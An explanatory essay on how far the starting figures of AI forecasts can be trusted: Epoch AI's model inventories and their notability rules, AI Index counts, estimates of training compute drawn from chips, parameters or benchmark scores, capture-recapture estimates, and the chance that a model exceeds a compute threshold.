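# How reliable are the model counts, compute estimates and benchmark scores that AI forecasts start from?

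## How AI forecasts use a starting point

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence are projections, made by measuring or estimating the current state of AI, working out how fast it has been changing, and extending that change into the future. The current value is the baseline. It tends to get less attention than the curve that starts from it, although an error in the baseline carries directly into the forecast.

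A forecaster who wants to predict how many AI models will have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training by the end of 2028 first needs to know how many already have. She could use the list of models at or above 10^25 operations kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The list has 33 entries, but her starting count would be two, because only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26.

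The count may be one rather than two, because Epoch AI marks its Opus 4 figure "Speculative" and thinks the true value probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the 10^26 threshold. Another eight entries have no compute figure because their developers published too little to estimate one. The list also has nothing later than mid-2025, so it omits Astra, the subject of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Forecasts for 2028 that start from two models will differ from those that start from 30, even if they assume the same growth rate.

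### The things people measure

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts its training data well. Each adjustment uses arithmetic on decimal numbers. A single step of that arithmetic, such as 3.5 × 7.1 (the example in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, 2024), is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

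Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers use to train AI models, peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers reach that total in months by running tens of thousands of chips at once. At this scale, people mostly compare models by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, above which someone counts or regulates a model.

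An inventory is a list of models, computing clusters or incidents, with their dates and properties. Forecasters often work from one part of Epoch AI's inventory, the notable models. A model is included if it advanced the state of the art, was cited often, had a great many users, cost a lot to develop or mattered historically. The reporting lag is the delay between a model's release and its entry in the inventory. A snapshot is an inventory as it stood on a given date, which is worth recording because the size changes. Published sizes for the full database differ, presumably because they were written at different times: "over two thousand" models in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), over 3,500 on Epoch AI's page about the dataset and over 3,700 on the page with the 33 large models.

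When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, an analyst can estimate it from other known values, such as the model's test scores. This method, called imputation, produced the numbers for some of the 33 entries.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test models. The model runs inside software called a harness, which determines which tools the model can use, how much it can keep in memory and how many attempts it gets. A score therefore describes the model and harness together. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

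A score of 70% means little until somebody has given the same tasks to people. Their measured performance is the human baseline, and it depends a good deal on who those people were and how long they had. (The word "baseline" does double duty here. A human baseline is a point of comparison, and a forecast may or may not start from it.)

To measure a model's time horizon, researchers time skilled people on tasks of varying length, then run the model on the same tasks and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours at 50% means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. Researchers also quote the horizon at 80% success, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

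### Counts, amounts and scores

Some baselines are counts, like the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters typically use a count to predict how many models a rule will cover in a later year.

Other starting points are amounts of compute, such as the amount used in the largest training run or the combined capacity of all the world's AI chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that this combined capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, which is a doubling time of seven months. A forecaster can use this rate and a present total to project capacity in 2028, for example.

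New capacity and total capacity can grow at different rates. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a doubling time of nine months, or growth of about 2.5 times a year, for the capacity added each quarter since 2024, whereas Emberson tracks the whole stock since 2022. Both can be correct, but a forecaster who takes the level from one and the growth rate from the other will get a wrong answer.

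Forecasts can also start from a score, either on a single benchmark or on a composite such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. These forecasts usually predict when models will reach a given score. Their starting points go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a new record on the index, 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and noted that the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted a lower score. Forecasts that still started from the previous record had the wrong level and possibly the wrong slope.

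### Level, growth rate, target

Underneath, these forecasts have the same structure. There is a present level, a growth rate and a target, and for anything that grows by a constant factor each year the arithmetic is:

level × (growth per year)^years = target

A forecaster uses the starting level and the growth rate to calculate how many years it will take to reach a target. For a count forecast, she chooses a date instead of a target and calculates the quantity at that date.

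Epoch AI once forecast that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP of training compute in 2024 if the frontier, then at 10^25 FLOP or more, kept growing fourfold a year. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10^26 is 4.8 times higher. At fourfold annual growth, training compute would reach 10^26 FLOP a little over 13 months after GPT-4's release, in spring 2024.

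The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was in fact Grok-3, in February 2025. The growth rate was apparently not too high, since the same line, extended to February 2025, reaches about 3 × 10^26, and the estimate for Grok-3 is above that. The line is smooth, but the frontier moves in jumps because only a few companies train models of this size, and each does so only occasionally. Another model may also have crossed 10^26 earlier without its developer publishing the figure. A backtest, in which a forecaster tries a method on past data and compares its forecasts with later results that were held back, can reveal this sort of miss before anyone relies on the method.

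Benchmark scores need a different calculation. A percentage score cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100. For an index with no upper limit, a forecaster can add a fixed number of points each year instead of multiplying.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well models predict the next piece of text in a held-out dataset. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mathematical results that Pachocki calls groundbreaking began with a model that scored about 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7.

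That gives a level and a target, but the rate has to come from the post's plot. The curve steepens sharply in 2026, so the forecast date for reaching 0.7 depends on which part of it the reader extends. Nobody knows how low the measure can go. Pachocki expects progress to appear slower as models near the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger increase in intelligence. A straight line could therefore mislead even if it fitted these numbers perfectly.

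### Four ways a baseline goes wrong

Suppose an inventory lists 40 models above some threshold but misses ten others because their makers announced them only in Korean, on a site that the inventory's keepers never read. This baseline is incomplete even though every entry is correct, because its total is 20% below the true count of 50.

Suppose a ministry's briefing gives the number as 12, which was correct in March. By December, when a forecaster copies it into her spreadsheet, the correct number is 21. Her baseline is outdated, and she can't tell that from the number alone.

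A mismeasured baseline contains a wrong value. For example, an analyst might assume that a training run lasted 100 days and estimate its compute at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the run actually lasted 30 days, the true figure is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the analyst has wrongly counted the model as above 10^26 FLOP.

The misdefined baseline is, to my mind's eye of most checklists, invisible.

 

Checking that a starting number is accurate does not show whether it measures what the forecast is about. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when software could take over from court interpreters, and starts from a score of 94% on a benchmark of written translation. The score is current, complete and accurate, but it doesn't measure how well the software interprets speech in court, such as the testimony of a frightened witness who mumbles.

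Forecasters can fix an incomplete baseline by searching more widely and an outdated one by collecting current data. They can address a mismeasured baseline by measuring better, or at least by giving a realistic error range. None of these repairs helps with a misdefined baseline, for which the forecaster needs either a different quantity or an argument that connects the one she has to the one she wants.

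Whether a baseline is defined correctly also depends on the question being asked. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This is sensible for someone counting large training runs but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, gives too low a count for a regulator whose rules treat each released variant separately.

Errors in the starting level can also distort the growth rate. If an inventory misses half the models every year, its counts are half what they should be, but its growth rate is still correct. Reporting lag makes it likely that an inventory misses mainly recent models, and growth then looks slower than it is. In Epoch AI's data, the yearly number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch attributes this mostly to gaps in the data but says some of the fall may be real.

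### Who relies on these numbers

Regulators need compute estimates and model counts wherever a law contains a compute threshold. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and the Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26. Regulators use the compute estimate to determine whether the rule applies to a model, and the count to determine how many models they will have to supervise.

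*Data-Centric AI Governance* argues that limits based on training compute are a simplified proxy that may not track the risk, in part because more efficient methods let developers do more with less compute. Epoch AI defends training compute as a useful proxy because it is linked to benchmark performance, but also expects a fixed threshold to cover increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. The two positions are close, since compute can separate strong models from weak ones in any given year even as the amount needed for a given ability falls.

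Developers set their own thresholds, usually based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. The framework may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

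In his post, Pachocki also proposes common limits for developers, based on perplexity (his measure of text prediction) together with other measurements. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by presenting his own company's curve and warning that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models kept gaining the abilities the limit was meant to control.

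Forecasting panels depend on baselines because their members usually reason from a present value, which they either take from the question or look up. In March 2025, for example, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment in the largest training run of 2028 and compared their answers with its own scenarios.

Timeline modellers, who estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, need baselines for several quantities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that shifting compute away from capabilities research from January 2027, and capping that research at 15% of compute, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In their example of a company's disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. If the real share were 30%, the same cap would remove much less compute from that research, and the delay would presumably be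 shorter.

Anyone building or judging a baseline can work roughly in the order in which errors enter. They can start with the list of models, then move to estimates of compute that developers did not publish, and only then to a projected count. Benchmark scores need checks on the benchmark itself, on the people and task times behind any human comparison, and on any index that combines several benchmarks. The forecaster can then calculate how much an error in the starting level would change the forecast. Surveys come last because whoever writes the questions has to choose a baseline and later grade the answers against it.

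## Checking which models an inventory includes and misses

Many published counts of AI models come from Epoch AI's database. The AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), uses it. The database's criteria for including a model are fairly loose. The model must have reliable documentation, include a part that learns from data, and have been trained, which rules out purely theoretical designs.

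The notable label is harder to get. A model needs at least one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest
- historical significance on a par with the above

Staff can also add a model at their discretion. They normally judge "best performance" on a benchmark with at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication. But they accepted GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, because of comparisons on a weather database that isn't a benchmark. Two careful people applying these rules would both include GPT-4 but would probably disagree about a fair number of specialised models.

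Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Epoch AI considers its coverage most thorough for language and vision models since 2018. The database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from that period, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. It had only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, mainly ones mentioned in textbooks and reviews. Researchers released far more models after 2018, but Epoch AI also searched those years more thoroughly, so the increase from 131 language models to 1,801 reflects both. Staff usually add prominent new models within days but can take months to add less prominent ones.

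### Fixing the definition

Epoch AI has changed its rules for notability. A February 2024 version of its *Epoch Database Guide* required 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. Its data page still gave 1,000 in January 2025, as did a note in its report on compute thresholds that May. The June 2026 documentation requires 5,000. The changelog, which has entries up to July 2025, doesn't record the change, and the data page still gave 1,000 in July 2026. Anyone comparing a 2025 count with a 2026 count therefore has to work out which rule produced each.

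A model with 3,000 citations, few users and a small budget could have counted as notable in 2025 but not in 2026. Such models tend to be older and academic, since citations take years to build up. The higher citation threshold therefore removes models from past years, and new academic models take longer to qualify.

The cost rule has a different effect, because its threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). One per cent of that is about $1 million, so the relative part of the rule has probably set the threshold since around 2023. Once a model costs $1 billion, the threshold will be $10 million, and a company that trains a $3 million model every year will have stopped qualifying on cost. The count therefore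 shows how many models cost at least a hundredth as much as the most expensive one, rather than how many cost more than a fixed amount, and it can stay flat while the industry grows.

Forecasters can fix this by applying one rule to every year. Epoch AI lets people download all its entries, including models it doesn't class as notable, with columns for date, compute, cost and citations. A forecaster can then count, for example, every language model above 10^24 FLOP, regardless of how Epoch AI currently defines notable. Citations are harder to use consistently because the database holds only the latest count for each model, and a 2018 paper has had seven more years to collect them than a 2025 paper. A fairer rule would be something like 1,000 citations within two years of publication, but applying it requires archived copies of the database.

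Recounting an inventory's entries also catches errors in its published totals. Epoch AI's April 2024 report on large models gives the number of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 as 11 in one place and two in another. Epoch had found 81 such models by 2024, so the count grew about sevenfold or about fortyfold, depending on which 2020 figure is used.

Inventories can define models differently enough to reverse a ranking. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gave a world total of 3,755 large models, with China first. Almost a year later, Epoch AI's whole database, which goes back to the 1950s, contained fewer models than that. Among Epoch AI's notable models for 2025, the United States leads China 50 to 30. A question such as "when will China overtake the United States in model releases?" can't be answered without specifying which inventory to use.

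### From 324 models to 84

In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI based its projections on notable models with specific estimates, which made up 26% of the known models above this threshold. Because 324 is a minimum, the actual share could be lower.

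The notability rule excludes 168 of the missing models, and a forecaster can include them by dropping the rule. The other 72 are notable but have no compute value, so someone has to estimate one for each.

The same two filters, plus a choice about what counts as a separate model, explain why there are so many different totals for 2023. In March 2025 the database had 105 notable models for that year. Epoch AI's report two months later has 70, presumably because it leaves out models that developers made by training an existing model further. Requiring a known compute value reduces that count to 44.

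Coverage is much better for models trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP, so multiplying every count by four to make up for the gap would be a mistake. In May 2025, the largest known training run used more than 1,000 times that much compute. A very large model is notable as soon as it is released because of its cost, and it often leads on some benchmark, while a small model may take years to gain citations or users.

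Epoch AI's search methods also favour large models. For its April 2024 report, it looked up the top performer on every benchmark with over 100 entries on Papers With Code, a site that collected research papers and leaderboards. It also checked models on the repository Hugging Face that had at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and over 100 downloads. Staff searched the web in 15 languages besides English, reading the first 100 results for a few keywords in each. The Chinese searches were among the most productive and found many large models that staff hadn't known about. A large model has more chances of being found this way than a small one from a company with no English website, which might have only one.

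Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these figures, an inventory can include every model near the frontier and still miscount those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Inventories omit models that nobody has announced. Some developers may train large models without telling anyone, and Epoch AI does not know how many such models exist. The "unreleased" category in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which contained ten of the 61 notable models for 2024, covers only models that developers described publicly but kept for themselves or a few partners. It can also be unclear which model a product uses. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, for example, may have run on an OpenAI model or on one of Salesforce's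 own.

Even when a developer announces a model, it does so some time after finishing it. A count of models released by the end of 2028 will therefore be lower than the number companies have trained by then. A forecast question should state whether it counts released models or trained ones.

### Did model releases fall in 2024 and 2025?

The AI Index has reported a fall in the number of notable models two years in a row. Because each edition uses a new snapshot of Epoch AI's database, anyone can check these claims by comparing the editions. The totals below come from the labels on each edition's charts.

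| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition (snapshot of 17 March 2025) | 2026 edition (snapshot of 12 February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 51 | 37 |
| 2022 | – | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 |

In the 2025 edition, releases fell 42%, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. Eleven months later, the 2024 total had risen by 37 to 98 and the 2023 total had risen to 119, which reduced the drop to 18%. Much of the decline that Stanford HAI had tried to explain was therefore due to models missing from the earlier count.

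Every total from 2016 to 2020 fell between the two snapshots, with 2018 losing 14 models, while every total from 2021 to 2024 rose. This is roughly what one would expect if Epoch AI had raised its citation threshold and kept adding recent models, although neither organisation gives that explanation. Changes to the inventory alone raised the apparent growth between 2018 and 2023 from a factor of 2.1 to a factor of 3.2.

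The 2026 edition reports another decline, from 98 models to 95. According to a footnote, Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models, so totals may not match the previous year's. The comparison is also uneven because, at the time of the snapshot, the 2024 models had been out for at least 13 months and some 2025 models for only six weeks.

The web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, while the full report lists 50 and 30. The web page has no date and no explanation for the difference. A later snapshot of the data seems the most likely reason, because the combined count rises from 80 to 94, or about 18%, the same as the rise in the 2023 total between the first and second editions that reported it. The difference could also be a correction. Someone has evidently edited one of the versions, because they also disagree on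 whether GPT-4o's yearly water use could exceed the drinking water needs of 12 million people or 1.2 million. If the web version does use a later snapshot, the American and Chinese models plus South Korea's five already total 99, one more than the full report's total for 2024, so the count no longer falls from 2024 to 2025.

A forecaster who has only the full report can correct for the lag like this:

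1. Collect dated snapshots of the same inventory, and apply one definition to all of them if the entries are available.
2. For each past year, divide the second count by the first, to see how much a total grows in the year after it first appears.
3. Multiply the newest total by that factor.
4. Do the same for the year before, using the growth from second count to third, because that total isn't finished either.

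The 2023 total grew from 89 in its first edition to 105, a factor of 1.18, and the 2024 total grew from 61 to 98, a factor of 1.61. If the 2025 total of 95 models grows by similar factors, it will reach between 112 and 153. The 2024 total should grow again too. The only example of such later growth is the 2023 total, which rose from 105 to 119, a factor of 1.13. The same growth would take the 2024 total from 98 to 111. With these corrections, the number of models released in 2025 was between about the same as in 2024 and 38% higher.

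That range is wide and comes from only two past years. The factors also reflect any changes in Epoch AI's rules and in how hard its staff searched. Still, the reported fall from 98 to 95 is much smaller than the usual revisions, and I would not base a forecast on it.

A simpler check is to compare each year's total at the same age. On first appearance, 2023 had 89 models, 2024 had 61 and 2025 had 95. On second appearance, 2023 had 105 and 2024 had 98. 2024 looks weaker than 2023 at both ages, though by only 7% on the fuller count, and 2025 looks stronger than either on first appearance. If anything, that comparison understates 2025, because Stanford HAI took the 2026 snapshot about five weeks earlier in the year than the 2025 one.

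Epoch AI's model counts have declined slightly since 2021. Epoch attributes part of this decline to lag, because the decline began even earlier in a snapshot of its database from a year before. A peak caused by lag moves to a later year with each new snapshot. The AI Index's peak has stayed in 2023 for two editions, which is some evidence that part of the 2024 dip was real.

The check can also show that lag isn't the explanation. The AI Index listed no notable models from academia alone for 2024, and Stanford HAI cautioned that academic papers can take years to gain recognition. But the 2023 total included 15 academic models when it was equally new. Universities may really have fallen behind, or Epoch AI may have searched harder the year before, since in autumn 2023 it was planning a drive to add 1,000 systems. We can't tell which from the counts.

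If there are no old snapshots, the safest course is to drop the latest year and fit the trend to the rest. Losing that year matters in a field that changes this fast, but the forecaster can probably keep it for models near the frontier, which Epoch AI adds within days.

### Supercomputers and incidents

Nobody knows the true number of AI models, so an inventory's total can't be checked against it. Coverage is easier to check for hardware, because public estimates exist of how many AI chips manufacturers have made and sold. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and compared their combined performance with those estimates. They concluded that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Without the outside estimates, it would have been hard to tell that a list of 500 systems missed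 most of the capacity.

As with models, the dataset covers the largest systems better than smaller ones. It includes about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues estimated that performance grew 2.5-fold a year, using 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Missing thousands of small clusters shouldn't distort that estimate, but missing leading systems could. Several large systems from 2017 and 2018 are well above the trend, and Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether these remained the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset lacks some later systems that surpassed them.

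Country shares are more sensitive to uneven coverage. In the dataset, the United States has about 75% of capacity and China 15%. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, but they acknowledge that coverage varies by company, sector and type of chip. If the dataset covered 7.5% of capacity in China and 15% everywhere else, China's true share would be 26% and the American share 65%. One known gap is Google, which uses its own chips internally and publishes little about where they are.

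The effort that goes into finding AI incidents can change as fast as the number of incidents. AI News, an online publication, reports from the 2026 AI Index that documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If the true number of incidents had risen by 20%, and the share that was documented had risen by 30% because more journalists were looking, the count would have gone up by 56%. The published totals are equally consistent with a 55% rise in incidents and no change in reporting.

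Scaling up for late entries would make this worse if growing attention were already inflating the latest year. A better check is to search both years using the same outlets, keywords and hours of work. If a fresh search of 2024 finds 80 incidents that the original one missed, the rise was partly due to more thorough searching. Another option is to count only incidents so serious that somebody would have reported them in either year, such as deaths. The numbers will be small, but changes in attention should affect them less.

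### Estimating what no list contains

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If 60% of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably included about 60% of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used with two lists of AI models in place of the two catches.

Suppose one list has 60 models above some threshold and a second, compiled separately, has 40, with 24 models on both. The first list contains 24 of the 40 models on the second, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all models, there are 60 / 0.6 = 100. As a formula:

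estimated total = (models on list A × models on list B) / models on both

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different models, so 24 of the estimated 100 are on neither. Both lists must use the same definition and cover the same period. Names also need careful matching, because a model listed under a different name on each list is counted as two models, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate.

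The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a model's chance of being on the other. For AI models this is usually false, because famous models are more likely than obscure ones to get onto any list. Suppose there are really 150 models, 50 famous and 100 obscure. List A has 40 famous models and 20 obscure ones, and list B has 30 and 10, so the lists still have 60 and 40 models. If chance alone decides the overlap within each group, the lists share 24 famous models and two obscure ones. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 26, or about 92 models, which is about 58 too few.

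Estimating each group separately fixes this. It gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 famous models and 20 × 10 / 2 = 100 obscure ones, which are the true numbers. A forecaster could split the lists by compute, country or type of developer, but the groups quickly get small, which makes the estimates less reliable. If the lists had shared one obscure model instead of two, the estimate for that group would have been 200.

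Two real inventories for 2023 show how hard the conditions are to meet. Stanford HAI counted 89 notable models in Epoch AI's database and 149 foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) in Ecosystem Graphs, a separate Stanford resource, but it doesn't say how many were on both lists. If 60 were, the formula would give a total of 221, and if 80 were, 166. But the lists use different definitions, so neither total would mean much unless someone first limited both lists to models that meet a common rule.

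The Epoch AI and Ecosystem Graphs lists aren't independent either. Epoch AI says in its guide that it found some of its models through Ecosystem Graphs. Copying from one list to the other increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also falls if both lists tend to miss the same models. Stanford HAI warns that Ecosystem Graphs may underreport models from China and South Korea, and its 2025 AI Index raises the same concern about Epoch AI's coverage of countries that get less attention. An estimate from these two lists is better read as a minimum.

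The estimate leaves out models that have no chance of appearing on any list. In its 2024 search, Epoch AI found no large model in the scholarly literature that its other methods had missed. With that result, the formula gives an estimate of zero missing models. The result is good evidence that the search had found most of the large models described in papers, but it doesn't show whether the search missed a model inside a commercial cybersecurity product whose maker has never published anything about it.

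## Estimating training compute that developers do not publish

Forecasters need compute figures, but 72 of the notable models in Epoch AI's count had no specific compute estimate. A few developers publish the total compute used to train their models. For other models, *Estimation*, part of Epoch AI's database documentation, explains how to estimate it from the hardware, from the size of the model and its training data, or from the model's benchmark scores.

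### Chips and training time

The compute of a training run is the product of the number of chips, how long they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Utilization is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

OpenAI wrote that it trained ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day, so 250 chips running for ten days would give the same total. At 16-bit precision a V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With a utilization of 30%, the calculation is:

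2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI published the chip-days but neither the precision nor the utilization, so Epoch AI had to assume both. Assuming 50% utilization would have given 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, two-thirds more than its estimate. The choice of precision can change an estimate even more, because chips calculate much faster with shorter numbers. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for one week on one V100 but didn't give the precision, so the compute estimate could vary by a factor of four depending on the precision alone.

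### Parameters and training data

For most language models there is a shortcut:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens are counted again on each pass.

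Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI prefers this calculation when it has the numbers, because it doesn't require guessing the utilization, but the result can still be wrong. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion are active, using the total makes the estimate 20 times too high. Some papers also count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which halves the reported compute.

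The bigger obstacle is that developers of closed models, whose parameters outsiders can't download, almost always keep the parameter count secret, according to *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026). In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate it by asking models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. A model can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning, so it has to store the fact, and storage takes parameters. Li fitted the relationship between scores on these questions and parameter count using 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public. When Li left a model out and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two.

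That is good accuracy for this field, but estimating compute also requires the number of training tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, compute depends on active parameters, but recall tracked total parameters more closely (total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters 41%).

### Benchmark scores

If a developer keeps a model's hardware, size and training data secret, its benchmark scores may be the only evidence left for estimating its training compute. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose compute it knows, on benchmarks such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid of score against compute, an S-shaped curve that is flat at low compute, rises, and flattens again near the maximum score. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. If three benchmarks gave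 1 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would be the median, 2 × 10^25.

Training methods improve, so newer models reach the same score with less compute. A curve fitted to old models would therefore overestimate the compute of new ones. To limit this, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

It then tested the method on held-out models whose training compute was known. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Of the seven tests it lists, five gave estimates that were too high, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value. Five of the seven involved training runs below 10^25 FLOP, and the estimates put two of those above it. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. An error of a factor of 2.2 is enough to put a model close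 to a threshold on the wrong side of it.

The test also covers only models whose developers released enough information to check the estimates. Closed models, whose compute has to be estimated, may be more efficient than these.

Epoch AI doesn't use the method on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning model GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, yet OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The article estimates that reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, by roughly a factor of ten for the same performance. An estimate from scores could therefore be about ten times too high, and would probably show GPT-5 using more compute than GPT-4.5.

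Reasoning models also make it harder to decide what the total should include. In its estimates of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for the o-series of reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one. Whether the large model's training compute counts towards the small one's total depends on how the total is defined, so more disclosure would not settle it.

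### Error bands and the chance of passing a threshold

Epoch AI labels its records by uncertainty. Each label stands for a 90% interval, so the true value should fall outside that interval one time in ten. The label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the label indicates.

A forecaster can turn a label into a probability by assuming that errors are log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor. Suppose a model's training compute is estimated at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90% interval that extends tenfold either way.

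1. The threshold of 10^25 is twice the estimate, and log10(2) is 0.301.
2. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side. A factor of ten is 1 on this scale, so one standard deviation is 1 / 1.645 = 0.608.
3. The threshold is 0.301 / 0.608 = 0.495 standard deviations above the estimate. A normal distribution has about 31% of its area beyond that point.

The model therefore has about a 31% chance of being above 10^25 FLOP, although a simple count would leave it out.

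| Epoch AI's label | 90% interval | Chance of exceeding 10^25 if the estimate is 5 × 10^24 | If the estimate is 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 either way | 15% | 85% |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 31% | 69% |
| Speculative | factor of about 31 | 37% | 63% |

The expected number of models above the threshold is the sum of these chances. Ten models that each have a 31% chance add 3.1 to the expected number, whereas a simple count would include none of them.

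### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI marks nine of the 33 models on its list as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. These labels seem to correspond loosely to the three bands in the table. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate in its documentation, but marks it as low-precision on the list.

Several entries depended on judgement. Inflection, an American AI company, said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, whose reported compute was 1.0 × 10^25. Llama 4 Behemoth has a high-precision label even though, according to its entry, Meta was still training it. Epoch AI included Sora and Veo, which generate video, because they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly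 under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI and Google had plenty of chips.

Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. If all 22 belonged on the list, it would have 55 entries.

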